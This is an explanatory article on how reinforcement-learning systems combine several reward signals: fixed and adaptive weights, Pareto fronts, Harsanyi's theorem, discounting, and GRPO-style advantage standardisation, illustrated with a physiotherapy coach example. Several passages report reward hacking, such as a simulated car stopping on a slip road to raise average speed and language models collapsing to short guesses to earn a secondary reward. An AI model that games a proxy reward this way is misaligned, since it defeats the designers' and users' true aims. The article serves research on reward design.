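# Combining several reward signals into one: fixed weights, adaptive weights and the misspecified reward

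## From several objectives to one reward: the parts and the problem

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make actions with high rewards more likely. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which gives a probability for every available action in each situation. The actions might be a robot's movements or the words in a language model's response.

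Most tasks have more than one aim. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a water reservoir whose operators have the conflicting aims of generating power, irrigating farmland and avoiding floods. Training algorithms maximise one number, so somebody has to combine the aims into a single reward and decide how much weight each one gets. These weights can stay fixed or change with the user, the situation or the progress of training. Whether changing the weights fixes a bad reward depends on what is wrong with it.

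### Why the algorithm needs one number

A training algorithm has to determine which of two policies is better. With a single reward, a policy's value is the sum of its expected rewards over time, with later ones usually counting for somewhat less. Of any two policies, either one has the higher value or they tie. If the rewards stay separate, the value is a list of numbers and the comparison can fail, because one policy may bring more comfort and the other more exercise. Hayes and colleagues explain that several rewards order policies only partially, whereas a single reward orders them completely, so with several rewards no policy is best until someone supplies information about priorities.

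Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) works out the conditions on goals under which the hypothesis is true, rather than affirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that these conditions limit a single reward to encoding goals that are comparable and share a common measure. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) also argues that a single number cannot represent a strict order of priority, in which a lesser aim only breaks ties, and that weights miss some trade-offs altogether.

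### Channels, rules and weights

A reward channel is one separately computed reward signal, such as a comfort rating or a check that the task is done. The function that turns the values of all channels into one number is the aggregation rule. For K channels, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, write it in the general form

R = f(r1, r2, …, rK)

where r1 to rK are the channel values for one action or response. The training algorithm receives only R. The function f could take the smallest channel value, or it could be a gate, which pays one channel's reward only if another channel's condition is met. The commonest choice is the weighted sum, also called linear scalarization:

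R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wK·rK

Each weight is the amount that one unit of its channel adds to R. By convention the weights are positive and sum to 1, and only their ratios matter. The robot-learning paper *SUN* (2026) gives the example that weights of 1 and 2 express the same preference as weights of 2 and 4. With two channels, a single number w therefore sets both weights, w and 1 − w.

For example, a physiotherapy coach program that guides a patient through exercises might have two reward channels, comfort and exercises completed, each scored from 0 to 1. It can behave in three ways. Push makes the patient do every exercise. Soothe keeps the patient comfortable but skips most of the exercises. Pace achieves a moderate amount of both. If w is the weight on comfort, the rewards are as follows.

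| Behaviour | Comfort | Exercises completed | R at w = 0.4 | R at w = 0.5 | R at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Soothe | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Pace | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Push scores 1 − 0.8w and Soothe scores 0.2 + 0.8w, so they tie at w = 0.5. Push is the best policy when the weight is lower than that, and Soothe is the best when it is higher. Changing the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore reverses the coach's behaviour, while changing it from 0.51 to 0.99 has no effect. Pace doesn't score highest at any weight, although a physiotherapist might well choose it.

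All three behaviours lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A fourth behaviour that scored (0.5, 0.5) would not, because Pace scores higher on both channels. The front excludes such behaviours but doesn't rank those that remain, so the choice among them depends on the aggregation rule.

Real coaches of this kind exist. Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, trained a policy for a robot that leads shoulder exercises and decides how many repetitions to ask for. It learned on simulated patients, which the team modelled on sessions in which 33 healthcare practitioners acted out the part of a patient. The reward is

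R = 0.8·(repetitions achieved / repetitions expected)² + 0.2·(1 − (exertion − 3)²/α)

where exertion is the patient's own rating on a ten-point scale, 3 is moderate effort, and α sets how steeply the reward falls away from 3. In the simulation, a patient who gets too high a target simply does as many repetitions as he can manage, so the repetitions term gives the robot no reason to hold back. Bettosi and colleagues included the exertion term because without it the robot would drive patients on at the risk of injuring them.

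### Where the weights come from

For that robot, the designers chose weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and added that experimental results could guide further tuning. Weights are usually chosen this way. Hayes and colleagues describe how an engineer writes a reward, trains a policy, watches what it does and rewrites the reward until the behaviour is acceptable. They object that nobody inspects the combinations the engineer never tried, and that engineers end up settling trade-offs that the people affected should decide. Weights that stay the same throughout training are called fixed weights, whoever picks them. In *SUN*, a language model picks them from a description of the task.

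Adaptive weights depend on data, context or the course of training. People can rate or compare outputs, and a program then fits weights that reproduce their judgments. The fitted weights may be the same for everyone, or a program may compute context-dependent weights afresh from the situation, the user or the prompt. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, cite a system by Wang and colleagues that balances 19 objectives for a language model, including honesty, verbosity and safety, according to context. They also cite an agent by Harland and colleagues that responds to a user's displeasure by apologising, revising its model of the user's preferences and switching to another policy.

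Weights can also depend on the learner's progress. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (Yuh and Jain, 2026) describes a tutor for people learning to land a simulated drone. Its three channels reward self-confidence that matches the learner's skill, a suitable mental workload, and advancement from novice towards proficiency. The weights start equal. After each block of ten landings, the program measures how far the learner is from each goal, for instance by squaring the gap between average confidence and average score, and moves weight towards the goal with the largest shortfall. With the published settings, if the confidence gap is ten points and the workload gap is five, practically all of the target weight goes to confidence rather than workload. The leading goal changed during training for 16 of the 40 participants. Because all 40 trained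 under this rule, the study cannot show whether changing the weights helped them.

The most elaborate method learns the weights, which are then called meta-learned weights. A program trains a policy under some set of weights, scores that policy on a second measure, called the outer objective, and adjusts the weights to raise that score. For the coach, the outer objective might be how far the patient can lift an arm after three months.

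### From the reward to a training update

Much of the recent evidence on combined rewards comes from language models, and many of those experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses (64 in the original work) and each response receives a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every response:

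A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and an advantage further from zero produces a larger change. Earlier methods typically trained a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict the reward; GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage therefore depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group.

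If the coach tries each of its three behaviours once, with a comfort weight of 0.6, the rewards are 0.52 for Push, 0.68 for Soothe and 0.55 for Pace. Their mean is 0.583 and their standard deviation is 0.069, so the advantages are about −0.91, +1.39 and −0.48. Training moves the coach towards Soothe and away from the other two. Multiplying R by ten would not change these advantages, because the mean and the standard deviation would grow by the same factor.

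### Five errors under one name

The true objective is what the people concerned want from the system, and the proxy reward, R, stands in for it during training. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes misspecification as the gap between what a designer intended and implemented. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) instead calls a reward misspecified if the policy an agent finds for it fails to meet the user's expectations. Judging by the outcome is better, because many errors in the reward are harmless. If the right comfort weight is 0.7 and the designer writes 0.6, the coach soothes either way. So reward misspecification here means a difference between the proxy reward and the true objective that changes which behaviour is preferred.

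Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true objective. Li and colleagues use a formal test for this risk from Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a coach gives comfort a weight of 0.4 and the patient's own weight is 0.6, their rewards rank Push and Soothe in opposite orders, so the coach's reward is hackable.

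Such reversals have different causes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately built nine faulty proxies in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. The true reward fell with five of them: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four that measured the wrong thing, and the only one that measured too narrow an area. Nine hand-made cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are a reason not to treat every misspecification as a problem with the weights. There are five kinds of error to distinguish.

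The simplest is the *wrong exchange rate*. The channels are sound and a weighted sum is appropriate, but the weights do not match what people want, as with the patient whose coach pushes at 0.4. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) measured a similar effect in simulated arm movements. It varied the weight on saving effort from 0.05 to 20, and the arm tended to succeed less often at its task once the weight reached about 2.

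*Unequal scales* can produce the same behaviour even when the designer's weights are right. If the designer rightly gives comfort a weight of 0.6, but the software records exercises as a count from 0 to 10 while comfort still runs from 0 to 1, Push earns 4.12 and Soothe 1.40, so the coach pushes. The remedy is to measure how widely each channel varies, whereas a wrong exchange rate calls for asking people what they want. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) scores every task 0 or 1 because tasks with large rewards would otherwise dominate the learning signal when training on many tasks at once. In the physiotherapy robot's formula, an exertion rating of 7 makes the second term about −0.87 before the final normalisation, which outweighs the repetitions term's maximum contribution of 0.8. The nominal weight of 0.2 therefore has a large effect,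 though a clinic may want a penalty that harsh for overexertion.

With the *wrong form of combination*, the channels are accurate and the scales agree, but the objectives do not trade off as the rule assumes. A sum lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on another. If the clinic needs at least 0.5 on both channels, only Pace qualifies. A rule that took the smaller of the two scores would pick it, with 0.55 against 0.2 for the others. Li and colleagues rewarded a language model for solving mathematics problems correctly and for answering in under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When trained on correctness alone, the model, Qwen3-4B, solved 63% of test problems at least once in four attempts. With the two rewards added in equal parts, it solved 22%, and its answers shrank to a bare guess of nine tokens. A weight of 0.9 on correctness gave 21%, and taking the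 smaller of the two rewards gave 22%, so replacing a sum with a minimum is not enough by itself.

An *unmeasured objective* is one that the people concerned care about but no channel measures. The coach's patient may want to learn to exercise alone at home, but R has no term for that. In the epidemic simulation of Pan and colleagues, one proxy accounted for health and the economy but left out the political consequences of restrictions.

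The remaining error is a *channel that can rise without the thing it measures*. Bettosi and colleagues' robot asks patients how they found the exercise, and a language model turns the reply into an exertion score. That score matched an expert's exactly in 48% of cases and to within one point in 94%. The robot's policy controls only the number of repetitions, but a coach that also chose its own words could learn to phrase the question so that patients answer cheerfully. *Human-Machine Co-Adaptation for Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation via Dual-Agent Multiple Model Reinforcement Learning (DAMMRL)* (2024) infers a patient's comfort from smooth motion with almost no acceleration, but a limb that does not move also has no acceleration, so it could be scored as comfortable. Pan and colleagues observed this kind of error in a trained system. They wanted short journeys at a motorway junction but rewarded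 high average speed. Small policies let the controlled car merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger policies stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed but kept that car from completing its journey.

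## Fixed weighted sums: when they are right and what they can reach

Pitis (2023) remarks in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that designers often combine objectives ad hoc, without a clear justification. The weighted sum has a justification from economics. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that, under a few conditions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences. The theorem can be applied to rewards by treating each reward channel as a member of the group.

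### Two arguments for adding

Harsanyi assumed that each member, and the group as a whole, chooses consistently between gambles. The usual standard of consistency is that of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Preferences must not run in circles, for example, and a person who prefers A to B must still prefer it when both options carry the same added chance of C. Anyone who meets their conditions acts as if to maximise expected utility, the average utility of a gamble's outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. Harsanyi also assumed Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. It follows that

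V = c + w1·V1 + w2·V2 + … + wK·VK

where V is the group's utility, V1 to VK are the members' utilities and c is a constant. Pitis points out that these weights are the same in every situation and under every policy. If the premises hold, then, a designer who varies the weights by context is making a mistake.

The theorem doesn't specify how large the weights should be. It also requires everyone to assign the same probabilities to events, and people often don't. For example, a physiotherapist may think a hard exercise plan has a 90% chance of restoring a patient's shoulder, while the patient thinks the chance is 30%. Pitis suggests computing everyone's utility with one agreed set of probabilities, such as the program's own. Using the program's probabilities is reasonable if they are based on better information than the people it serves have.

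For the physiotherapy coach, Pareto indifference is the premise most likely to fail. Suppose a patient has one painful day and one good day. The coach can soothe on the painful day and push on the good one, or do the reverse. Both plans total 1.2 on comfort and 1.2 on exercises, so every fixed weighted sum scores them equally. But if comfort matters more to the patient when he is in pain, he will prefer the first plan. Vamplew and colleagues describe the same pattern in animals. In a brain region that helps represent the value of possible rewards, the value of food is higher when the animal is hungry, and the value of drinking is higher when it is thirsty.

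The designer can respond by raising the comfort weight on painful days, or by keeping the weight fixed and redefining the comfort channel so that a point of comfort counts for more when the patient is in pain. The coach receives the same reward either way. A context-dependent weight therefore does not refute Harsanyi, because it may only make up for a channel that leaves out the context.

Decision analysts have a different argument for adding, which concerns one person with several aims. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain that the person's utility is a sum if his preferences meet a condition called additive independence. If his aims are comfort and exercise, his choice between gambles must depend only on the chances of each level of comfort and each level of exercise, not on which levels occur together.

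A pair of coin tosses tests this. The first gives the patient either full comfort and all his exercises, or neither. The second gives him either full comfort without exercises, or all the exercises without comfort. Each toss offers a 50% chance of full comfort and a 50% chance of a full set of exercises. Under additive independence the patient must be indifferent between them, and a weighted sum scores both at 0.5, whatever the weight. But a patient who gets little from either a comfortable session without exercise or a session so unpleasant that he dreads the next will prefer the first toss, because it could give him both comfort and exercise.

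Keeney and Raiffa have a weaker condition for such people. It requires only that the patient's choice between gambles on comfort stay the same whatever the fixed level of exercise, and the reverse. If each channel's score already measures the patient's utility for that channel, the result is

u = k1·comfort + k2·exercises + (1 − k1 − k2)·comfort·exercises

When k1 and k2 are both 0.2, Pace has a utility of 0.40, while Push and Soothe have 0.36 each. So a patient with ordinary preferences can favour Pace, the only behaviour that no weighted sum selects.

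### Testing a reward with lotteries

Asking people which gambles they prefer can also expose a bad reward before training. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a self-driving car whose total reward, or return, is 10 for reaching its destination, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These values rank the outcomes sensibly, but the training algorithm maximises the expected return. A trip with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9·10 − 0.1·50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. The agent therefore sets off, although people would rather leave the car where it is.

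The indifference point, the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, is one in six here. If the public would tolerate one crash in 10,000 trips, the return for a crash would have to be about −100,000. Knox converts indifference points into kilometres per collision so designers can compare them with human drivers' records.

Published rewards do badly on even simpler checks. Knox and four co-workers reviewed 19 papers on autonomous driving and, for nine of the rewards, could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher return. For example, if each stretch of progress adds 1 and a crash subtracts 1, a car that crashes after four stretches ends with 3, and a parked car has 0. Knox also reports that 22 of 24 expert practitioners designed their most recent reward by trial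 and error. Someone watching a trained policy can miss these errors, because the policy shows only what one algorithm learned in one setting. In a small test environment, the reward that gave the best performance with one set-up was sometimes not the best with another.

For the coach, lottery questions can find the right weight or show that there isn't one. The patient compares a guaranteed session of full comfort and no exercise with a gamble between a perfect session and a worthless one. The weight on comfort is the chance of a perfect session at which he finds the two options equally good. The same question about a session of exercise without comfort gives the weight on exercise. If a fixed weighted sum fits his preferences, the two weights add up to 1. If he answers 20% both times, they add up to only 0.4, so no fixed weight fits. The missing 0.6 is the coefficient of the product term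 in Keeney and Raiffa's formula.

### Why no weight selects Pace

The scores of Push and Soothe, 1 − 0.8w and 0.2 + 0.8w, add up to 1.2 at every weight, so the higher one is at least 0.6, above Pace's 0.55.

The reason is clearer on a graph with comfort on one axis and exercises on the other. Behaviours with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weight sets its slope. Maximising R means sliding this line as far outwards as it can go while still touching an available behaviour. The segment from Push to Soothe passes through (0.6, 0.6), and Pace sits in a dent just inside it, at (0.55, 0.55). Whatever its slope, the line passes Pace before it reaches at least one of the other two.

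If Pace improved to 0.61 on both channels, it would lie slightly beyond the segment and win at weights between about 0.49 and 0.51. If it improved to 0.7 on both channels, it would win at weights between 0.375 and 0.625. An engineer who tries only a few weights could therefore miss a good compromise that another weight would select.

From cases like this, researchers often conclude that fixed weights provably miss parts of the Pareto front. Vamplew and colleagues expect weights to miss the trade-offs in the front's concave regions, which are dents like the one that holds Pace. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same claim to argue against training language models on a single reward. Neither work mentions that the claim depends on the system having to follow a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation. A stochastic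 policy can choose actions at random, which changes the shape of the front.

### Mixing policies fills the dent

Suppose the coach tosses a fair coin before each session and pushes on heads and soothes on tails. Its expected scores are 0.6 for comfort and 0.6 for exercises, both higher than Pace's. Pace is therefore no longer on the Pareto front once such mixtures are available, and a weighted sum that does not select Pace has not missed a point on the front.

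Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that this holds for any task with finitely many situations and actions and a fixed number of steps. The expected returns of all stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove the same for tasks that continue indefinitely with discounted rewards, and show that the corners correspond to deterministic policies. Because the shape has no dents, every point on the front maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights.

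A stochastic policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum in which every weight is positive. If a weight may be zero, policies that aren't Pareto optimal can also maximise the sum. With all the weight on comfort, a coach that keeps the patient fully comfortable and skips every exercise ties with Soothe. For deterministic policies, Qiu and colleagues confirm that weights can miss some Pareto-optimal choices. A language model normally picks its words at random from a set of probabilities, so its policy is stochastic and the usual objection doesn't apply to it in that form. However, the proofs cover the set of all possible policies, and a neural network can represent only some of them.

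Even where weights can reach every point on the front, the designer may not be able to use them to choose a particular point. At w = 0.5, Push and Soothe tie, and so does every mixture of them. The only weight at which the half-and-half coach is optimal therefore also makes a coach that pushes every time optimal. Under GRPO, if all the sampled sessions are Push or Soothe, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero, so training has no tendency to move the coach towards an even split.

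Qiu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). They recommend replacing the sum with Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable score on each objective. With equal weights, this gives a 50/50 random choice between Push and Soothe, or Pace if the coach is not allowed to randomise.

### Average scores and single sessions

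The coin-tossing coach averages 0.6 on both channels, but every session scores 0.2 on either comfort or exercises. If the clinic requires at least 0.5 on both, every session fails even though the averages pass.

The formula with the product term gives the mixture a utility of 0.46 when applied to the average scores, which is more than Pace's 0.40. When applied to each session before averaging, it gives the mixture 0.36, which is less. A patient with these preferences should therefore want the mixture if the utility of the average scores matters, and Pace if the average utility across sessions matters. Hayes and colleagues call these criteria scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns, respectively. A weighted sum gives the same answer under both.

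The right criterion depends on what accumulates for each patient. If the coach tosses its coin before each of 40 sessions, and the shoulder responds to the total amount of exercise, the patient will end up close to the averages. He may also judge his comfort over the whole programme. But if the coach tosses once and treats him the same way for three months, he gets either misery or almost no exercise, and it doesn't help him that another patient got the opposite. Even with a toss before every session, a patient who gives up after three hard sessions won't end up close to the averages.

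### What a single reward can express

A designer who finds no suitable weights might look for another single reward that ranks policies correctly. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when such a reward exists among Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. They say a reward expresses a task if it ranks all policies correctly.

Requiring only that the reward make the right policy optimal is too weak a test. Skalse and Abate show that every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. For example, a designer who already knew that Pace was best could reward the coach only for doing what Pace does. In complex tasks, though, training seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training finds.

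On this stricter standard, if some Markovian reward expresses a ranking based on the expected totals of several rewards, a weighted sum of those rewards does too. Skalse and Abate compare this result with Harsanyi's theorem, but they had to prove it separately. Harsanyi allowed for every gamble over a finite set of outcomes, while policies can produce only some gambles, and there may be infinitely many possible courses of events.

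The result also rules out many rankings that people might want. Skalse and Abate work through four of them.

| Ranking | How it would compare two coaches |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | By expected comfort, with exercises used only to break ties |
| Best worst score | By whichever expected score is lower, comfort or exercises |
| Number of targets met | By how many of the expected scores reach their targets |
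| Constraint | By exercises, once expected comfort has reached a set minimum |

A Markovian reward can express none of these except in trivial cases, such as when every policy already meets the minimum. Strict priority shows why. A comfort weight of 0.99 ranks Soothe, Pace and Push by comfort. But some mixtures of the three score a ten-thousandth of a point lower than others on comfort and a tenth of a point higher on exercises. These mixtures get the larger weighted sum, since 0.01·0.1 is larger than 0.99·0.0001. With a heavier weight on comfort, the same problem remains for pairs whose difference in comfort is even smaller.

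Such reversals may do little harm, since a patient is unlikely to notice a ten-thousandth of a point, but Skalse and Abate leave it to future work to bound the loss from using a weighted sum as an approximation.

The theorem also allows aggregation rules that are not sums. A reward equal to the lower of the coach's two scores at each session is still Markovian, and it favours Pace. Under this reward the coin-tossing coach gets 0.2 at every session, whereas the table's ranking by best worst score gives it 0.6 and puts it ahead of Pace. Skalse and Abate's proof concerns rankings that average the scores first and then combine the averages. For one patient in one session, combining the scores first may be better. Such minimum rules, and gates, have their own problems.

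Attitudes to risk raise a similar difficulty when a task has many steps. Someone may prefer a certain return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble averages 5.5. To reproduce this preference, a designer would want a new reward whose total grows more and more slowly as the original total rises. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward does this in general if the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, is at least 0.5. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, and a Markovian reward doesn't take this into account. There are exceptions in environments where each situation can arise in only one way, because the situation then reveals what came before it.

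These limits apply to the reward, not to learning itself. Skalse and Abate suggest that an algorithm could keep the channels separate and improve a smooth function of their expected totals. Each update would then be equivalent to one on a weighted sum of the channels, with weights that change with the policy. With the product formula above, the weights would be 0.8 for comfort and 0.32 for exercises if the coach always pushes, and the reverse if it always soothes.

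### Objectives that discount the future differently

The weighted sum can also fail when objectives have different discount factors. Pitis gives the example of a person who either works or plays each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, so its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The person adds the two values with equal weights, as Harsanyi's theorem allows.

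| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But the same calculation gives the same answer the next day, so the person puts off work again. He ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. A coach that discounted comfort steeply and recovery gently would postpone exercise in the same way.

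Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights solves the problem in general. To Harsanyi's premises he adds dynamic consistency, which requires today's preferences about tomorrow's actions to match tomorrow's own. If two objectives have discount factors γ1 and γ2, and the combined preference has the factor γ, the premises lead to

w1·γ1 = w1·γ and w2·γ2 = w2·γ

If both weights are nonzero, all three discount factors must be equal. The argument for a fixed weighted sum holds when the objectives share a discount factor, but imposing a common factor on objectives that have different ones does not solve the problem. In the example, a day of play is worth more than a day of work, so the person would play forever under any common factor.

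Pitis solves this by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. After one day, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.5 and the weight on work from 1 to 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is then worth 0.5·0.5 + 0.9·0.9·3 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9·3 = 2.70. The person therefore works, as he planned. A program needs to store only one extra number per objective. The weights change only to keep him to his original plan, without any new information about what he wants.

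That can be a drawback, because people change their minds and the first day's preferences would govern every later day. Pitis therefore proposes gradually replacing the old weights with current preferences. In a variant of the example, the person comes to want play only every tenth day. When each update kept 90% of the old weights, the plan scored 3.105 by the first day's standards, against a maximum of 3.200, and still settled into play every tenth day.

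### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter, as part of a wider dispute about what a single reward can achieve. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising one reward in a rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. Its main example is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, but AlphaZero learned all of these because they helped it win. On conflicting aims, the paper states that one reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. It describes multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions seldom generalise.

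Vamplew and colleagues reply that the opposite is true. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods built for lists also handle single rewards, but not vice versa. They grant that an agent with one reward might develop separate internal drives, just as evolution selected only for reproduction but produced animals with hunger, thirst and a need for company. But they think it is more practical for designers to build in the separate objectives.

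Skalse and Abate's theorems concern Markovian rewards, so they don't refute what Silver and colleagues say about risk in *Reward is enough*, where the reward comes from the environment and can depend on the whole history. If the coach received one reward at the end of a three-month programme, computed from a full record, that reward could reflect risk aversion or equal the lower of total comfort and total exercise. But it could not rank coaches by the utility of their average results across many programmes, because no single programme contains that average.

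The geometric argument of Vamplew and colleagues is also much weaker when policies can be stochastic. Their argument from changing priorities does not depend on geometry. An agent that receives the channels separately can learn about other trade-offs while it follows the current one, and can switch almost at once when priorities change. If the weight on a patient's comfort rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a program with separate records can rescore every past session, which it could not do from the combined reward alone because there is no way to work out how much of a session's 0.52 came from comfort. Separate channels also make it easier to find out, after a bad result, which trade-off led to it and what result another would have produced.

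Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even found a company. Vamplew and colleagues object to this scenario on safety grounds. They liken it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that consumes all available resources, and enslaves humanity, to make paperclips. If an agent had several objectives, safety could be one of them, but a system can exploit several faulty measures just as it can exploit one. Vamplew and colleagues accept that their approach would not guarantee control of a superhuman system.

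Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Silver and colleagues ask where abilities come from, and suggest that many different rewards could produce similar abilities. A squirrel might need the same skills whether its reward was for avoiding hunger or for surviving as long as possible. But which reward the coach maximises matters a great deal for the patient, however skilled the coach becomes.

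## Scale, difficulty and training progress: weights that correct the learning process

A channel's influence on training depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary among the responses the algorithm compares. If every sampled session gets the same comfort score, comfort can't make one session look better than another, whatever its weight.

Suppose that two channels have equal weights and uncorrelated scores, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.3. Their variances add, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(0.81 + 0.09), or about 0.95. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, under GRPO with large groups, the correlation between such a channel and the advantage is the channel's standard deviation divided by that of the sum. The correlations here are 0.95 and 0.32. Squaring them shows that the channels account for 90% and 10% of the variation in the advantage,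 even though their weights are equal.

The problem gets worse if one channel tends to fall when the other rises. If the correlation between the two is −0.5, the general formula of Ichihara and colleagues gives a correlation of −0.19 between the less variable channel and the advantage. Training then tends to lower that channel's score even though its weight is positive.

Reward channels can influence training unequally because their scales differ. Even when two channels both run from 0 to 1, one can vary more than the other, and the amount each varies changes as the model learns. A designer can measure this variation before training and choose weights to offset it, but those weights may be wrong a few hundred steps later.

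### What GRPO's standardisation removes

GRPO adds up the channels' rewards and then standardises the total with its advantage formula. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, with two responses to a prompt and two channels that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the responses' totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. (The paper divides by the sample standard deviation; the version in the earlier coach example would give −1 and +1 in both cases.) A response that satisfies both channels is therefore reinforced no more strongly than one that satisfies a single channel.

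In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for the continuous scores they use to train image-captioning models. If the other responses in the group stay the same, a response's advantage depends only on the sum of its channel scores. This is reasonable if the weights express what people want, since two responses with the same weighted sum are then equally good and the algorithm should treat them alike. In the two-response case, the division causes the problem by removing the size of the gap between a good response and a bad one.

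The same division can remove a weight altogether. Suppose a model gets a hard mathematics problem and earns a reward for a correct answer and a smaller reward, w, for a short one. In a group of n responses, none is correct and k are short, so the only rewards are 0 and w. Then

mean = k·w/n

standard deviation = w·√(k·(n − k))/n

advantage of a short response = (w − mean) / standard deviation = √((n − k)/k)

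and w has cancelled. If two of eight responses are short, each of them gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether w is 0.5 or 0.01.

Li and colleagues, who derive this result, conclude that no single weight is safe when some prompts are much harder than others. A small weight limits the secondary reward's influence on problems the model sometimes solves, but not on those where every attempt fails. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a deliberately flawed reward for negative final answers, using weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Nearly all the answers eventually became negative at every weight, though smaller weights delayed this collapse.

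Without the division, a short response's advantage would be w·(1 − k/n), so the weight would not cancel out. Some versions of GRPO omit the division. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. In testing, 0% of the model's outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

### Standardising each channel separately

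The methods in *MO-GRPO* and *GDPO* reverse the order of the steps. They standardise each channel within the group and add up the results afterwards:

A = w1·(r1 − mean of r1)/(standard deviation of r1) + … + wK·(rK − mean of rK)/(standard deviation of rK)

In MO-GRPO all the weights are 1. GDPO lets the designer choose them, then standardises the weighted sums again across the whole training batch so that advantages don't grow with the number of channels. With K uncorrelated channels and equal weights, each channel's correlation with the advantage is 1/√K. For the two channels with spreads of 0.9 and 0.3, each correlation is 0.71.

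In the two-response example, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of ±1.41 before the batch step, twice those for totals of 0 and 1. When three responses all total 1, two of them through one channel and the third through the other, GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO improves on this by giving nonzero advantages, but the two channels' standardised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and GDPO gives zero as well.

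GDPO preserves the weight that GRPO erased. It applies the weights after standardising each group, then divides the advantages for every prompt by the same number. If the brevity weight is 0.1, groups whose answers differ only in brevity produce small updates compared with groups whose answers differ in correctness. The weight would cancel again only if no group in the batch contained both correct and incorrect answers.

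Standardising each reward separately corrects the physiotherapy coach's scale error, in which the software counts exercises from 0 to 10 but comfort from 0 to 1. With a comfort weight of 0.6 and one session of each behaviour, the advantages are −0.19 for Push, +0.30 for Soothe and −0.10 for Pace, whether exercises are counted from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 1, so the coach soothes as the designer intended.

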